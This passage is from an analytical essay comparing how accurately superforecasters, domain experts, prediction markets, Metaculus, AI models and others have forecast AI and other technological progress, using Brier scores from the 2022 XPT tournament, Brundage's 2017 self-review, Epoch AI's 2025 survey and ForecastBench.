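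Another format breaks a broad scenario into measurable signs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for three scenarios about US–China tensions and the AI industry, choosing near-term predictors for each scenario and at least one metric for each predictor. A crowd forecast the metrics, and CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with projections from past data. This showed how the method works but did not test whether it gives better forecasts. The closest thing to a test is Steinhardt's forecast for the MATH benchmark, which he built up from separate possible improvements. It was accurate, but it was a single forecast of a quantity by one person.

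For threshold events, the difficulty is putting the parts back together. Say a robot must pick a garment from a pile, spread it flat, fold it and keep up with a shop employee, and the roboticist gives each step an 80% chance by 2030. If the steps are unrelated, the chance of all four is

$$0.8^4 \approx 41\%$$

but if they all depend on the same advance in robot hands, it is 80%. The roboticist still has to judge how closely the steps are connected, and that judgement affects the answer more than small changes to the individual probabilities.

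*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were better at forecasting whether an event would happen than when. The study covered technological events, so it is more relevant here than most of the other evidence. Its finding suggests a more practical division, in which an organiser could ask experts whether a capability is achievable and what might block it, and take the date from a trend wherever one exists.

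### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A price of 40 cents implies roughly a 40% chance of the event. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so traders have a reason to look for information and act on it.

That incentive weakens as the date gets further away. Suppose the market price implies a 10% chance that a quantum computer will break RSA-2048 within ten years, and a trader thinks the right figure is 2%. The trader can pay 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen. The expected payout is 98 cents, a gain of 9% over ten years, or less than 1% a year. A savings account would pay more, so the trader doesn't buy the contract and the market price stays too high. A market can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' deposits.

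There is very little evidence on how well markets forecast capability thresholds. The play-money market on Olympiad gold had a Brier score of 0.36 at its price of 40%, much better than the domain experts in the 2022 tournament. But this was one market on one event, and a trader had made the forecast worse by betting the price down to 40%.

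## Which kinds of forecaster were more accurate

A fair comparison between kinds of forecaster needs many questions that all of them answered under the same conditions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) comes closest.

### A tie in the 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, whose track records came mostly from questions that resolved within two years. The rest were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts, and later joined mixed groups and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what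 other participants would say.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile on a bell curve. The difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

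The experts who took part were unusual. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* note that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement particularly concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tie is therefore between superforecasters and experts with an unusual interest in existential risk, and it may not hold for a typical professor.

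### Opposite errors behind the tie

The two groups differed in accuracy on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
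| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the four results are not independent, because improvements in language models caused all of them. Counting them as a single event gives about 3 to 1, which is probably more accurate.

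The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts forecast that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts had expected 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

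On all six questions the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Errors like these can cancel out in an overall score. For example, an optimist might give every advance a 60% chance and a sceptic might give every advance 40%. If all the advances happen in one field and none happen in another with the same number of questions, the optimist's Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.36, the sceptic's are 0.36 and 0.16, and both average 0.26. The averages alone don't show that the optimist was more accurate in the first field and the sceptic in the second.

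The tie also owes something to the many questions about unlikely events, on which nearly everyone scored well.

### What the group median adds

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. If individual accuracy followed a bell curve, the median would be more accurate than about 84% of individuals.

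The arithmetic is easiest to see with the mean. For any yes-or-no question,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o)^2 = (\bar{p}-o)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The left side is the average of the individual Brier scores. The right side is the Brier score of the mean forecast plus the variance of the forecasts, which measures their disagreement. If one person says 10%, another says 50% and the event doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. Their mean forecast of 30% scores 0.09, and the variance is the other 0.04. The mean forecast's score is never worse than the average individual score, and the improvement is largest when forecasters disagree most. The formula doesn't hold exactly for medians, but a median also removes much of the individual error.

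Neither kind of average can remove an error that everyone shares. Both groups' medians for hydrogen were much too low, so combining them would not have helped. Shared errors may be why the group median showed only weak signs of beating a "no change" forecast and did not beat trend extrapolation. It was still much better than the individual forecasts, which beat neither benchmark.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

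The median expert in the XPT gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. The organisers hoped that short-run results would show whom to believe, but so far they have not, because the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

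One reason is that the two sides mostly agreed about the near future. According to a commenter on the announcement, the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, so neither group could be much more accurate than the other on those questions.

Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If half of the variation in measured accuracy is luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with 169 people. The result is therefore consistent with a modest link between accuracy and long-run views, but not a strong one.

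### Metaculus on its own AI questions

Forecasters on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, so they are harder to classify than the XPT's participants. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its resolved questions about AI. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

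Metaculus published the review partly to answer a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", which was based on a score of 0.237 on a subset of the questions. Metaculus replied that the review's score of 0.207 was clearly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and that questions can be hard even for a perfect forecaster. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time.

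The score is compatible with good calibration, as Metaculus says, but answering 50% every time is an easy baseline to beat. If 29% of the questions resolved yes, answering 29% every time would have scored as well. The scores are averaged over the whole time each question was open, including the last days, when the answer may have been nearly obvious. Many of the questions were about laws, funding or company strategy, so the scores don't directly measure skill at forecasting capabilities.

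The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a date or quantity. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier scores for every possible cut-off, such as "before 2024" or "before 2025". The community median scored 0.096, against 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. The weighted forecast was slightly worse than the median, at 0.103. One of the review's authors noted that the community had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that making the forecasts more extreme had worsened this.

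### One specialist's forecasts for 2017

Few specialists publish probabilities and then score them. Miles Brundage, the AI policy researcher who objected to the stories about expert opinion on Go, did so for 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he reports a Brier score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. His calculation seems to include a forecast he had said he would leave out because it applied only if another came true. Without it, the score for the remaining 11 forecasts is 0.21.

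Brundage thought he had done better on subjects he knew well and where he could extend a trend. Grouping his forecasts by their basis supports the part about trends:

| Basis of the forecast | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI scores on Atari video games | 3 | 0.12 |
| Optimistic experts, or the popularity of a research area | 3 | 0.45 |
| Other | 5 | 0.12 |

The second row contains forecasts that AI would nearly solve speech recognition, play the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge far better than a person, and make an impressive advance in applying skills from one task to another. Brundage gave each a 60% or 70% chance, and none happened. He concluded that he had relied too much on a few optimistic experts, partly because he spent much of his time with people who worried about rapid progress.

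The success of the trend forecasts is less secure than it looks. Two of the three overlap, since one was for a median Atari score of 300–500% of a professional tester's and the other was for 400–500%. The system that reached 434% used far more computing power than earlier ones. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped with the scoring, thought that all three forecasts would have failed if computing power had been held fixed. Marking them wrong raises the overall score to 0.30. Brundage's forecasts didn't specify computing power, so he was entitled to count them as correct.

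### Junior AI professionals

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a larger and very different group. Its 421 forecasters mostly came through social media and a newsletter about AI. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in the field, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Around the start of 2025, they forecast the best AI scores at the end of the year:

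| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much closer than the XPT's, but they looked only a year ahead, and news helped the forecasters. On the mathematics test, the median forecast before OpenAI announced its o3 model was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

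The same people did worse on threshold events. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to each question. Three questions about one company are a small sample, and forecasters had to predict how OpenAI would rate its models as well as what the models could do.

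About a third of the forecasters also gave ranges that they expected to contain the answer 80% of the time. On average, 77% of the ranges contained it, with the share varying from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for the software test. That is much better than the pandemic experts did, though people who choose to give a range may be more careful than most.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. As in the XPT, a year or two of results did not distinguish in accuracy between people with very different long-run views. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote in her review on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about the tests and much too pessimistic about revenue.

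### Builders, company leaders and outsiders

No study seems to have scored company leaders and outside academics on the same questions about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the median expert on its panel expected much less AI progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did. Several of the panel's forecasts have since turned out far too low, which suggests the leaders were right to expect faster progress. But leaders usually don't give probabilities in their public statements, and carmakers' equally optimistic promises about driverless cars mostly failed.

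In the same panel, forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. Similar forecasts would earn the groups similar scores, so choosing one of these professions over another would probably add little accuracy on questions like LEAP's.

Forecasts by people who built the machines varied widely. For chess, Hsu's date was five years too early and Hyatt's was at least 13 years too late. The median forecast in the 1989 poll was closer than either.

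Investors also have a stake in the technology. The State of AI Report, one investor's yearly review, grades its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 made from 2018 to 2025. The forecasts didn't include probabilities, so the 48% hit rate could reflect either poor judgement or a preference for bold predictions.

### Experts and laypeople on human-level AI

People often cite Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) as evidence that AI experts forecast no better than anyone else. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, 62 from experts and 33 from non-experts, and reduced each to a single date. The most common answer in both groups was around 15 to 25 years away, with 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions falling between 16 and 25 years. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed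 a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing.

The comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether the prediction relied on expert authority instead of on a model or argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted a researcher could count as an expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both sets. Both authors agreed that there had been a mistake, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

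| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups did differ, although the data are very sparse. The people trying to build human-level AI expected it soonest, perhaps because few people who think it is a century away choose to make it their career. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* raises the related possibility that experts who volunteer predictions differ from those who answer polls. About two-fifths of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years, which fits that idea.

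Both versions of the study compared how far ahead people's predicted dates were, not how accurate they were. Two groups can predict dates equally far ahead even if one has better reasons. Another 2012 finding, which doesn't depend on the faulty column, is that predictions made at about the same time were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong, whoever made them.

### AI models as forecasters

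AI models have recently become good enough at forecasting to include in the comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute compares their accuracy with people's on ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, which was better than the public's score but worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters.

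Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that by August no forecaster, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. A forecaster could do well on these questions by copying the market.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published before the July report, objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in 2024, and on different questions from those the AI models now face. It adds that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its point about subject matter is sound, since forecasters rarely have a daily data series for predicting when a technology will first reach a threshold.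 ForecastBench's long-range questions have also not yet resolved.

### Do specialists know the bottlenecks?

People who trust specialists argue that specialists know what is holding a technology back, including problems outsiders have never heard of. Critics reply that specialists assume progress must come through the methods they already use, and so miss new approaches. Both arguments imply that specialists should usually expect slower progress than outsiders do, but only the first implies that the specialists would be right.

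Four comparisons allow a rough test:

| Question | Specialists compared with others | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|
| AI tests and Olympiad gold, 2022 | Expected more progress | Specialists |
| Hydrogen and carbon capture, 2022 | Expected more progress | Superforecasters |
| Driverless taxis in ten cities, 2016 | Expected less progress than Christiano | Specialists |
| Novices in a virology laboratory, 2025 | Expected more success | The other forecasters |

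Only the driverless taxi case fits the claim about bottlenecks, and the evidence for that case is Christiano's memory of three acquaintances. The virologists count against the claim because they overestimated the novices most. Hydrogen counts against it just as much, because its main obstacles were costs that specialists study professionally.

The criticism about methods has better examples, such as Hyatt on chess and CASP's organisers on simulating physics, but people found these examples in hindsight. It also can't explain why specialists expected too much of hydrogen and of the novices.

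Armstrong and Sotala proposed a different rule, that people forecast progress much better when it depends on "grind" (steady work and money) than when it depends on insight. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could sensibly predict. The record in mathematics mostly supports their claim about insight. But making hydrogen cheaper and building carbon-capture plants are largely grind, and forecasters got both badly wrong.

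In three of the four comparisons, the specialists expected more progress than other people. The experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable in the German and Austrian surveys also expected more, as did the optimists who misled Brundage about speech recognition. Brundage's remedy was to spend more time with sceptics about each technical area and to forecast only in areas he had studied himself.
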